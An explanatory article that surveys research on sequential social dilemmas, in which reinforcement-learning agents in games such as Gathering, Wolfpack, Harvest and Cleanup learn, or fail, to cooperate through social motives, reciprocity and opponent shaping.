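# Sequential social dilemmas: games for studying how learning agents come to cooperate

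## What is a sequential social dilemma, and what did the first two games show?

A sequential social dilemma is a game of many steps in which each player can gain by acting selfishly, but all of them end up worse off if everyone does so. In a fishery, for example, each boat profits from one more haul, but if every boat keeps fishing, the fish run out. Researchers build such games as small simulated worlds, place learning agents in them and record whether the agents come to cooperate. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind introduced the idea in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), which gave a formal definition and presented two games, Gathering and Wolfpack. Although the two games can have the same kind of payoffs, giving the agents a larger neural network made them more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack.

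### Agents that learn side by side

In reinforcement learning, a learner, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. It observes its surroundings, acts, receives a reward (a number, often zero) and adjusts its behavior. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. The value of a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 is 15 steps away, so it is worth 0.86 now. The survey's rule of thumb is to use γ = 1 − 1/T for an agent that expects to last about T steps, so 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 100 steps.

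When two or more agents share a world, the setting is a Markov game, a game of many steps in which the current state and all players' actions determine the rewards and the probability of each next state. The 2017 version has two players, who move at the same time and each see only part of the state. A player's long-term payoff is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, which depends on both its own policy and that of its co-player (any other agent in the same game).

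An independent learner is an agent that learns only from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment, so it can use any single-agent algorithm. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this simplification is exact while the other agents' policies stay fixed, but fails when those agents are learning too. In practice, according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the shifting environment makes it hard for agents to coordinate their actions.

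Leibo and colleagues accepted the flaw on purpose because they wanted to know what social behaviour a given learning rule produces, not to design a better algorithm. Real creatures that learn alongside one another also have to adapt to others whose behaviour keeps changing.

### The four inequalities

The best-known social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) describes it using two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both testify, each serves two. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three years. Whatever the other suspect does, testifying shortens one's own sentence, so two rational suspects both testify and each serves a year more than if both had stayed silent.

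Game theorists write such a situation as a small table, a matrix game, with four payoffs. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets when both defect. When one defects against a cooperator, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The table describes a social dilemma if it satisfies four conditions:

1. R > P: both cooperating beats both defecting.
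2. R > S: both cooperating beats being the lone cooperator.
3. 2R > T + S: both cooperating beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. Either T > R (greed: it pays to exploit a cooperator) or P > S (fear: against a defector it pays to defect too).

The 2017 paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma has R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4. It meets the first two conditions because 3 exceeds both 1 and 0, and the third because 2 × 3 exceeds 4 + 0. Greed is present because 4 exceeds 3, and fear is present because 1 exceeds 0. Two other classic games also meet the conditions for a social dilemma, but each has only one of these motives.

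| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |

In Chicken, the only reason to defect is greed. Against a cooperator, a player scores 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, but against a defector it scores 0 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. In Stag Hunt, the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will defect. Against a cooperator, a player scores 3 by defecting and 4 by cooperating, but against a defector it scores 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

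### What the table leaves out

Leibo and colleagues argued that matrix games leave out five features of real dilemmas. Real dilemmas unfold over time. "Cooperate" and "defect" describe whole policies, not single acts. Cooperation comes in degrees. Players decide only roughly at the same time, so one can see what the other is starting to do and respond to it. Players also have only partial information about the world and about what the other players are doing.

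The second complaint matters most. Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Matrix*, a later review co-written by Leibo, illustrate it with everyday acts such as walking forward, saying hello or opening a door. None of these is cooperation by itself. Only a whole sequence of acts can be, and no single moment in it distinguishes a cooperator from a defector. The review also describes the advantages of matrix games. A matrix specifies the incentives exactly, any laboratory can reuse it, and theory supplies an optimal strategy to compare with what people do. A replacement without those advantages would be worthwhile only if it led to different conclusions.

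### From behaviour to a payoff matrix

The 2017 definition keeps the four inequalities, but R, P, S and T are now long-term payoffs from whole policies. The researcher has to measure these payoffs, using the following procedure.

1. Choose a behaviour that tracks cooperation, such as how often a policy attacks, and set two thresholds on it. Policies below the lower threshold form the cooperating set, and policies above the upper one form the defecting set.
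2. Draw policies from the two sets and play them against each other in every pairing.
3. Average the returns for each pairing over many episodes. The four averages form the empirical payoff matrix.
4. Test the four inequalities on that matrix. If they hold from at least some states of the game, the Markov game is a sequential social dilemma.

In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. Two agents that reach the stag together get 25 each, an agent that reaches a plant gets 2, and an agent that reaches the stag alone loses 1. In one variant, the agents started in random places and the stag moved at random. The first player's measured payoffs over 5,000 episodes were R = 10.76, P = 1.93, S = 0.45 and T = 1.95. The first three inequalities all hold. There is fear because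 P exceeds S, and no greed because T is far below R, so the measured game is a Stag Hunt, as intended.

The measured R is less than half of the 25 that the rules give for a joint catch. The payoffs in the matrix are what those particular hunters achieved against each other, and more skilful hunters would have produced different ones. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) warn in their survey of the technique, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, that an empirical game typically covers only some of the possible strategies, and that its payoffs are estimates from noisy or sparse simulations. So whether any game analysed this way is classed as a social dilemma depends on which policies the researcher sampled.

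Leibo and colleagues acknowledged this. They argued that cooperativeness in sequential behaviour is usually a matter of degree, so researchers have to set thresholds on a continuous scale, and policies between the two thresholds belong to neither the cooperative nor the defecting set. Whether a game counts as a social dilemma therefore still depends on where the thresholds are set. The formal definition reflects this by including the two sets of policies along with the Markov game, rather than just the map and rules.

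The definition also assumes two interchangeable players. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) states the inequalities separately for each player, to cover games where the players' rewards differ. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) keeps the two separate sets of policies, uses learning algorithms to find them, and allows any number of players.

### Gathering

In Gathering, two players move around a grid collecting apples, each worth 1 to the player who collects it. A collected apple reappears after a set number of frames, which the researchers could vary to make apples plentiful or scarce. Each player can also fire a beam in the direction it faces, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a set time. Hitting a rival brings no reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

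Each agent learned independently with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much discounted reward will follow each available action. An agent saw 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and chose among eight actions: stepping in one of four directions, turning left or right, firing the beam, or standing still. The default network was small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. Agents acted at random at first, and the share of random actions fell steadily to one in ten. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and training in Gathering ran for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes.

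The measure of defection was the rate of beam use while both players were on the map. The agents learned to collect apples relatively peacefully when apples were plentiful or time-outs were short, and used the beam more when apples were scarce or time-outs were long. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training did change the rate of beam use, the rate nearly always rose.

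To build the payoff matrices, Leibo and colleagues classified policies by the environment in which they were learned. Policies learned with plentiful apples and short time-outs counted as cooperation, and those learned with scarce apples and long time-outs counted as defection. The researchers then matched the two kinds at each combination of scarcity and time-out length. Some combinations produced no dilemma, but where the inequalities held, the result was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed motivates defection because removing a rival leaves every apple to the attacker. Fear also motivates it because a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples. Two aggressive players tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone, which makes mutual defection bad but better than being the only one who cooperates.

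### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The rationale is that a lone wolf risks losing the carcass to scavengers, while two can guard it. Cooperation was measured as the average number of wolves present at a capture, because cooperating means hunting together.

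A larger bonus for joint captures raised that number, and so did a larger radius. Part of the rise from the larger radius would probably appear even if the wolves moved exactly as before, because a wolf that is nearby by chance is more likely to count as a partner. The bonus does not affect which wolves count as partners. Agents found two ways to cooperate. Some met first and then went after the prey together, while in other cases one wolf found the prey and waited beside it until the other arrived.

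In the payoff matrices, the cooperators were policies trained in worlds with a large radius and bonus, and the defectors were policies trained in worlds where both were small. Depending on the settings, the matrices matched Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt.

### The same matrix, opposite effects

Both games can reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma, so someone who modelled them as matrix games would use the same kind of payoff table for both and expect the same behaviour. Leibo and colleagues tested that expectation by changing the agents instead of the payoffs, training them with two sizes of neural network. Agents with the larger network defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. In DeepMind's summary, Leibo and colleagues add that agents with the larger network were more aggressive in Gathering at every level of scarcity they tried.

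Their explanation is that extra network capacity lets an agent learn the more demanding policy, which differs between the two games. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully with almost no attention to the other player, but aiming a beam at a moving rival is difficult, so the extra capacity goes into aggression. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter can ignore its partner, but arriving at the prey together is difficult, so the extra capacity goes into coordination. On this account, greater capacity does not by itself make an agent more selfish or more cooperative.

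A payoff matrix can't represent how hard it is to learn to cooperate or defect. Only the payoffs can be adjusted, and every player is assumed to know how to do both already. A learning agent has to find out which strategy earns more reward while it is still learning to carry out either one. It may never discover that cooperation is worthwhile if its early attempts are clumsy, or if its partner keeps defecting while it practises.

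The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. It comes from two network sizes, and the claim about difficulty is based on reasoning about the games, not on a separate measurement of how hard each policy is to learn. Gathering and Wolfpack also differ in many ways besides difficulty. A better test would hold the payoffs fixed and vary only how hard the cooperative policy is to learn.

Yasir and colleagues came close to that test with their grid Stag Hunt. They kept the rewards the same across eight variants and changed only three things: whether the agents' starting places were fixed or random, whether the stag's starting place was fixed or random, and whether the stag moved randomly or towards the nearest agent. In five variants, pairs of independent learners came close to hunting together consistently. In the other three, all with a randomly moving stag, they settled almost entirely for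 plants and earned about 4 between them, when a joint catch would have earned 50. Longer training and a search over learning settings did not help, but training first in a version where plants gave no reward did. Agents that learned to hunt there kept hunting after the plants regained their value, and earned far more than they could have by gathering plants.

In a control experiment, Yasir and colleagues trained a single policy to move both agents and maximise their combined reward, and it failed in the same three variants. This policy had no co-player to exploit or fear, so the failure was probably due less to conflicting interests than to the difficulty of learning to catch the stag. The result supports the 2017 argument, but Yasir and colleagues measured payoff matrices only for the three variants where cooperation had failed, so they did not show that the variants where it succeeded have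 matrices of the same type.

### Patience and memory

Other changes to the agents shifted behavior in the same direction in both games. Agents with a higher discount factor, which give more weight to later rewards, defected more readily. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this happens in Gathering because tagging a rival brings no immediate reward, only a later period of undisturbed collecting, so only a patient agent finds it worthwhile. When apples reappeared faster than one agent could pick them up, even patient agents did not tag each other. Leibo and colleagues offer no comparable explanation for Wolfpack.

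This seems to conflict with the usual view that concern for the future supports cooperation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived conditions under which that view holds for reinforcement learners. In one of their games, two agents meet repeatedly, and each can give the other a benefit b at a cost c to itself. Each remembers what both did in the previous round. A strategy that cooperates if both made the same choice in that round, and defects otherwise, is stable when γ > c/(b − c). With c = 1 and b = 3, γ must exceed one half. In another of their games, any defection degrades the environment for both agents, so cooperation can be stable without the agents remembering each other, provided γ is high enough.

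The two results are compatible because patience favours whichever policy brings its rewards later. In the games of Geng and colleagues, defecting lowers the defector's future rewards, whereas in Gathering a successful tag raises the tagger's. The Gathering agents also chose each action from their current view alone and had no record of earlier attacks, so they could not hold back out of concern for how a rival would later respond.

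Agents also defected less in both games when they stored more experience. Each agent learned from a constantly refreshed store of either 100,000 or 1,000,000 recent steps. The larger store gave an agent more experience of the other's behaviour. In Gathering, this helped it more with dodging the beam than with aiming it, and in Wolfpack, it helped the wolves learn to hunt together.

### How far the agents stand in for people

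Leibo and colleagues acknowledged that their agents were simple. Psychologists explain human cooperation partly by trust, mood and how much people care about others, and nothing in a deep Q-network corresponds directly to any of these. But researchers consider this family of algorithms a leading candidate theory of how animals form habits. The paper therefore limits its claim to whatever part of cooperation comes from habit rather than conscious deliberation.

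DeepMind's public summary was bolder than the paper. In it, Leibo and colleagues wrote that one can think of the trained agents as an approximation to the rational agent of economics, and suggested using them to test traffic or environmental policies. The paper's wording fits the experiments better. A fully rational player would take into account that its rival is learning and consider how its own conduct affects what the rival learns. The agents in Gathering and Wolfpack did neither, because the researchers made them independent learners to keep the problem tractable.

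## What happens when self-interested agents share a resource, and do built-in social motives help?

The agents in Gathering and Wolfpack met one co-player at a time. When researchers gave a larger group of the same kind of learners a shared, renewable resource, the agents became so good at harvesting it that they destroyed it. Later studies added social motives to the agents' rewards, such as a dislike of unequal earnings. These motives often produced cooperation, but a motive that worked in one game could fail in another. In some of the most productive groups, the poorest members ended up with nothing.

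### The Commons Game

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) built the Commons Game around a common-pool resource. Such a resource, like groundwater, is hard to keep people from using, and each user leaves less for the rest. In the game the resource is apples, which regrow faster when more uncollected apples are nearby. Once players strip a patch, no apples regrow there until the map resets at the end of the 1,000-step episode.

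As in Gathering, each agent learns independently with its own deep Q-network and can fire a beam that earns no direct reward. Here a single hit removes a player for 25 steps, but chasing and aiming take time away from harvesting.

An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, so the algorithm can learn to leave apples in place when nobody else will take them. In a group, other agents may take the apples that one agent leaves.

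Individual returns say little about how a group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues defined four outcome measures:

- Efficiency is the group's total reward divided by the number of steps.
- Equality is 1 − ΣΣ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣRᵢ), where Rᵢ is player i's total reward and N is the number of players. It is 1 when all earn the same. If one player out of five takes everything, it is 0.2.
- Sustainability is the average time step at which players collect rewards. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps scores about 500, and a map stripped early scores much less.
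- Peace is the average number of players not in a time-out.

### Plenty, collapse and recovery

Training went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. The agents began by wandering at random, learned to head for dense patches, and stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit.

Then every agent became so good at harvesting that the apples ran out about halfway through an episode. At the low point, the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when the agents were acting at random.

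Recovery began around episode 1,500. When apples were scarce, agents learned that tagging a rival left more for themselves, and they gradually began tagging when apples were plentiful too. Peace fell, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels. They recovered because tagged players could not harvest during their time-out, which reduced the number of harvesters to what the apples could support. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the tagging beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies, which supports this explanation.

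Beam use is also harder to interpret in the Commons Game. Leibo and colleagues counted it as defection in Gathering. Agents in the Commons Game use the beam just as selfishly, but they protect the resource as a side effect.

### Territory and inequality

In another run, only one of twelve agents could tag. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably. It earned more than the other eleven, who generally depleted the rest of the map. Economists would expect this from private property, since an owner who can exclude everyone else gets the whole benefit of harvesting sparingly.

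Perolat and colleagues then let every agent tag, but added walls that made some regions easier to defend, and inequality rose. The first agent to learn how to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. On one map where apples were spread unevenly, the others never caught up.

The researchers studied the incentives with a Schelling diagram, which plots what a cooperator and a defector each earn against the number of other players who cooperate. Here the two choices were policies that tag and policies that do not. After 500 episodes, each player who gave up tagging lowered everyone else's returns. After 3,000 episodes, a tagger earned more than a non-tagger whatever the others did. Everyone therefore tagged in the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. The group would have earned the most with seven non-taggers.

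### Harvest and Cleanup

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) studied two five-player games. In both, collecting an apple gives a reward of 1, and players can fine each other with a beam that takes 1 from the sender's reward and 50 from the target's. The fine replaces the time-out, so a punished player stays on the map and can keep harvesting.

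Harvest is a close relative of the Commons Game. On each step, an empty spot regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 |

Thinning a patch from three apples to one makes regrowth ten times slower, and taking the last apple ends it.

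In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but their growth depends on a body of water that fills with waste. Growth falls linearly as waste accumulates and stops once waste covers 40% of the water. (The paper's appendix gives the chance of growth as 0.125x, where x is the level of saturation. Taken literally, that would make apples grow faster in dirtier water, so it is presumably a mistake.) Each episode starts with the water too dirty for any apples to grow, so no agent earns any reward until one leaves the field to clean, and cleaning itself earns no reward.

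Harvest therefore calls for restraint, while Cleanup calls for work. Clean water in Cleanup is a public good, a benefit that some players work to provide and everyone enjoys. A player who does nothing in Cleanup is free riding on that work, whereas the same player would do no harm in Harvest.

With five players, the two-by-two payoff table no longer works, so Hughes and colleagues based their definition on the Schelling diagram. Let C(k) be what a player earns by cooperating when k of the others cooperate, and D(k) what it earns by defecting. A Markov game with N players, together with its sets of cooperating and defecting policies, is a sequential social dilemma if:

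1. C(N − 1) > D(0): everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting.
2. C(N − 1) > C(0): everyone cooperating beats being the lone cooperator.
3. Either D(k) > C(k) when k is large (greed) or D(k) > C(k) when k is small (fear), or both.

With N = 2, these conditions match the earlier ones, except that mutual cooperation doesn't have to yield more than taking turns exploiting each other. That suits Cleanup, where a group can do well with some players cleaning while others eat.

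To measure the curves, the researchers made some agents cooperators in Harvest by stopping them from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they made some agents free riders by removing their ability to clean, and gave the rest a small reward for the group's success. Both games met the definition, though as in the two-player case, this result depends on the policies the researchers chose to compare.

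### Adding envy and guilt

Ordinary self-interested learners did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave agents an intrinsic reward, a term that designers add to the game's own reward. They took it from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike earning less than others and, usually to a lesser degree, dislike earning more.

The original model compares single payoffs. In a game of many steps, two players who earn the same may collect their apples at different moments, so a step-by-step comparison would register inequality where there is none. The researchers instead gave each player j a running total of rewards that fades over time:

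eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here rⱼ(t) is the reward on step t, γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting that controls how fast old rewards fade. Agent i then learns from the following signal:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Each sum runs over the other players. The α term is disadvantageous inequity aversion (envy), and the β term is advantageous inequity aversion (guilt). The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

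Suppose one of five players has a running total of 10 and the rest have 0. The leader is 10 ahead of each of four players, so it loses 0.05/4 × 40 = 0.5 on that step. Each of the others is 10 behind one player and loses 5/4 × 10 = 12.5, more than twelve apples are worth.

These weights make fining attractive even though it lowers the sender's own reward. If one of the trailing players fines the leader, the sender's total drops to −1 and the leader's to −40, ignoring fading. The sender now trails three players by 1 each, which lowers its reward by 3.75. It also loses about 0.5 to guilt and 1 to the fine itself, so its total loss on that step is about 5.2, well below the 12.5 it would lose without fining.

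### Each motive suited one game

Guilt helped in Cleanup, but envy did not. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently and the group earned far more than selfish learners did. In Harvest, guilt brought a small improvement and envy a much larger one, even when only one of the five agents was envious. That agent fined players who overharvested, and the resource lasted, but the group lost a large part of its gains to fines.

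Hughes and colleagues explain this by timing. Taking too many apples brings an immediate reward, while the damage comes much later, and learning algorithms are poor at linking an action to a distant consequence. Guilt and fines penalize the agent sooner. In Cleanup, an agent that has pulled ahead can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning, because this produces apples for others. A fine can discourage an agent from eating but doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, a fine comes when and where the overharvesting happens, whereas guilt fluctuates with the changing layout of the apples and gives a noisy signal.

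In a test that delivered the intrinsic reward late, the benefit disappeared, both for guilt in Cleanup and for envy in Harvest. This is good evidence that the motives help agents learn, as well as changing what they are rewarded for.

A simplified version of their argument shows that guilt can sustain cooperation once enough agents cooperate, but has no effect when nobody does. Suppose defectors earn d in the short run, cooperators earn c, and a share q of a large group cooperates. A defector is then (d − c)q above the group average. If guilt subtracts g times that lead, defecting yields less than cooperating only when gq > 1. (This g is not comparable with the β of 0.05, which multiplies a gap built up over many steps.) Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", since cooperation in Cleanup needed a population made up of them.

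### Rewarding influence

Inequity-averse agents also have to see everyone's rewards, which is a strong assumption. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) instead tried giving agents an intrinsic reward for changing what their co-players did, regardless of what anyone earned.

To calculate this reward, the agent works out how each other action it could have taken would have changed a co-player's next move. Averaging over those alternatives gives the probability of each move if the co-player did not take the agent's action into account. The reward is the difference between these probabilities and the actual ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence and summed over all co-players.

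For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to move or stay still. A co-player heads for the orchard with probability 0.9 if the agent moves and 0.1 if it stays, so the average probability is 0.5. When the agent moves, its influence reward is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the co-player ignored the agent, the reward would be zero.

This formula has no term for helping others. But in Cleanup, one agent trained this way learned to move only when going after an apple and to stand still otherwise. Co-players could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view, and they responded to this information because it was useful.

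Jaques and colleagues tried three versions. The basic one needs access to the co-players' policies. Another rewards influence through messages. In the third, each agent learns its own model to predict what the others will do, so it only has to see their actions. The group's total rewards were:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
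| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat the selfish learners, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The researchers also left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Such runs score misleadingly well because four harvesters strain the resource less than five.

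Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent might also gain influence in ways that harm others. They argue, reasonably, that influence through messages is safer, because a listener trained only on the game's own reward can ignore a useless message, so a sender must offer useful information to influence it. In both games, listeners who were influenced more tended to earn more. But this argument assumes that agents meet repeatedly, because a sender that misleads its listeners loses influence only if it meets them again.

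### Who does the cleaning?

A group can earn a high total reward while dividing the work very unequally. When Jaques and colleagues trained agents to value the group's reward as well as their own, the total rose in both games. But in every Cleanup solution that scored above 20, at least one agent earned nothing.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, tried to prevent this by combining altruism with fairness. For two agents, the learning signal is:

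u = (α · R_self^ρ + (1 − α) · R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The R terms are discounted future rewards, so the agents compare future rewards rather than past earnings. α is the weight on an agent's own reward, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. In Cleanup, α was 0.3 and ρ was 0.2. If both agents get 5, then u = 5. If the other agent gets 10 and this one gets nothing, u is about 1.7. If this agent gets all 10, u is only about 0.02. With ρ = 1, which removes the concern for equality, u would be 5, 7 and 3 in the same three cases, and the agent would do best by giving everything away.

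The researchers made Cleanup harder by having the cleaning beam fail half the time. Both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse agents and none for selfish ones. In Harvest, efficiency was 0.72, compared with 0.43 for inequity-averse agents and 0.49 for selfish ones, although that comparison used a single random seed. In Cleanup, raising the altruism setting increased cleaning up to a point, while raising the fairness setting spread the cleaning more evenly without increasing the total. All the main comparisons used groups of two, where free riding is easier to notice than in larger groups.

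*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) studies larger groups of agents that cannot see each other's rewards. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and uses it to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees happen to them. An agent that has eaten apples, for example, can tell that a co-player eating one is being rewarded. In five-player Cleanup, selfish learners earned 248 in total, inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards earned 964, and inequity-averse agents that used their own estimates earned 1,353. The agents using estimates also shared both the apples and the cleaning fairly evenly, and the poorest of them earned about 250, compared with 96 for the poorest agent in the group that saw true rewards.

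These agents also counted what each co-player was about to earn, which roughly doubled their total. This adjustment, rather than hiding information, probably explains the improvement. Without it, an agent that has just cleaned looks poor even though apples are about to grow for it, and a guilty co-player may stop eating. But the adjustment failed when agents could see only part of the map, because they misjudged the others' prospects, and cooperation collapsed.

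Mohamed and colleagues' experiments also weaken the case for using envy to protect a shared resource. In a seven-player version of Harvest, inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards ended with an average total of −1,935, a result that only fines can produce. The runs varied enormously, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 4,576, so the average is a poor guide to a typical group. Still, the result shows that the policing Hughes and colleagues found useful can turn into a ruinous exchange of fines. Agents that valued the others' average reward earned a higher total, 657, but one agent took about 560 of it.

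### Do people behave like this?

Most of these motives come from research on people, but for years nobody had studied how people play Cleanup. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of five people play it. The groups cooperated when players could identify one another and track each other's contributions, but failed to cooperate when players were anonymous.

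None of the earlier motives would predict this, because guilt or altruism towards the group works just as well without names. The researchers therefore gave agents an intrinsic reward based on reputation, which penalises an agent for contributing less than its peers and, more weakly, for contributing much more. Like the people, these agents succeeded when identifiable, failed when anonymous, and took turns cleaning. The researchers do not claim that reputation is the only explanation.

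Their review of earlier work on Cleanup includes one experiment in which an evolutionary process selected the agents' intrinsic rewards. Altruistic motives did not evolve when selection depended on each agent's own earnings, but they could evolve when group members' fitness was linked. In the other studies, the designers built the motive in, and an agent without it could still profit from agents that had it.

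## Can agents sustain cooperation by reciprocating or by enforcing norms?

The guilty agents in Cleanup were easy to exploit, as is any agent that keeps cooperating with a partner who does not. Agents can protect themselves by cooperating only with those who cooperate in return. Such reciprocating agents have sustained cooperation in two-player games, and some have taught selfish learners to cooperate. In larger groups, agents can instead learn to punish whoever breaks a shared rule. This has also sustained cooperation, but the same learning process can leave a group enforcing a rule that helps nobody.

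### Tit-for-tat when no move is labelled

The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. The partner gains little by defecting and does best by cooperating.

Copying the other player's moves fails in a game of many steps because no single move counts as defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich studied this problem at Facebook AI Research in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), using a game called Coins. Two players move around a five-by-five grid where coins appear in either player's colour. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If both players take every coin they can reach, each scores zero on average.

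Their solution, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), judges a partner by how much it gains from its moves. It works as follows:

1. Before the game, train two pairs of policies. In one pair, each agent maximises its own reward, which produces a defecting policy. In the other, each maximises the sum of both rewards, which produces a cooperative policy.
2. Start the game with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner's move differs from the one the cooperative policy would have made, simulate many continuations from each of the two moves, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average reward is its gain from deviating.
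3. Add each gain to a running debt.
4. When the debt passes a threshold, use further simulations to find how many steps of the defecting policy would cost the partner more than the debt multiplied by a safety factor α, which is greater than 1.
5. Defect for that many steps, clear the debt and go back to cooperating.

Suppose a partner has a debt of 1 from taking the wrong coins, α is 1.5, and each step of mutual defection gives the partner 0.1 less reward than mutual cooperation. The punishment then has to last more than 15 steps. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that, with exact estimates, even an all-knowing partner does best by cooperating whenever the amTFT agent does. The proof requires the partner's loss from mutual defection to be large enough compared with the most it could gain from one deviation.

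They compared amTFT in Coins with policies that always cooperate or always defect, and with Grim, which defects for the rest of the game once its partner departs from the expected move. The second column below compares what a strategy earns against a defector with what a defector would earn against another defector. The third gives how much more a partner earns by always cooperating than by always defecting.

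| Strategy in Coins | Earnings against a copy of itself | Earnings against a defector, relative to defecting | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only amTFT made cooperation worthwhile for the partner. Grim did no better than constant defection because two cooperative players often make different moves that lead to the same result, and Grim treats every difference as a defection. Under amTFT, a harmless detour adds almost nothing to the debt. The pattern was the same in a version of Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 and the opponent loses 2, so the best joint plan is to keep the ball in play forever.

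Lerer and Peysakhovich also paired a fixed amTFT agent with a selfish agent that was still learning Coins. The selfish agent learned to cooperate, and both earned more than two selfish agents would have. When the fixed partner was instead an agent that always cooperated, the learner exploited it.

An amTFT agent needs a simulator of the game and a way to estimate its partner's rewards. The method also assumes that there is essentially one way to cooperate and one way to split the rewards. That holds in Coins, where each player has its own colour, but not in Cleanup, where the players would first have to decide who cleans.

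### Shaping what the other agent learns

An amTFT agent can teach a learner, but its design doesn't account for how the learner learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method whose learning rule does. LOLA, developed at Oxford, OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, began the line of work known as opponent shaping, in which an agent's learning accounts for how its own behaviour changes what its co-players learn.

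Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers, or parameters, that define the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected discounted rewards. An independent learner improves its policy by moving θ₁ a small step in the direction that raises V₁ fastest, written ∇₁V₁, as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead considers the reward it will get after the other agent has taken its own next learning step. This gives the update

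θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

where δ and η set the sizes of the two agents' steps. The first added term is the independent learner's update. In the second, ∇₂V₁ describes which changes in the co-player's policy would benefit the agent, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ describes how a change in the agent's own policy would redirect the co-player's learning. Multiplied together, they push the agent towards behaviour that teaches the co-player something useful to the agent. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent benefits when its co-player cooperates more, and the co-player will learn to do so if the agent answers cooperation with cooperation. The extra term therefore favours reciprocity, although no part of the formula mentions it.

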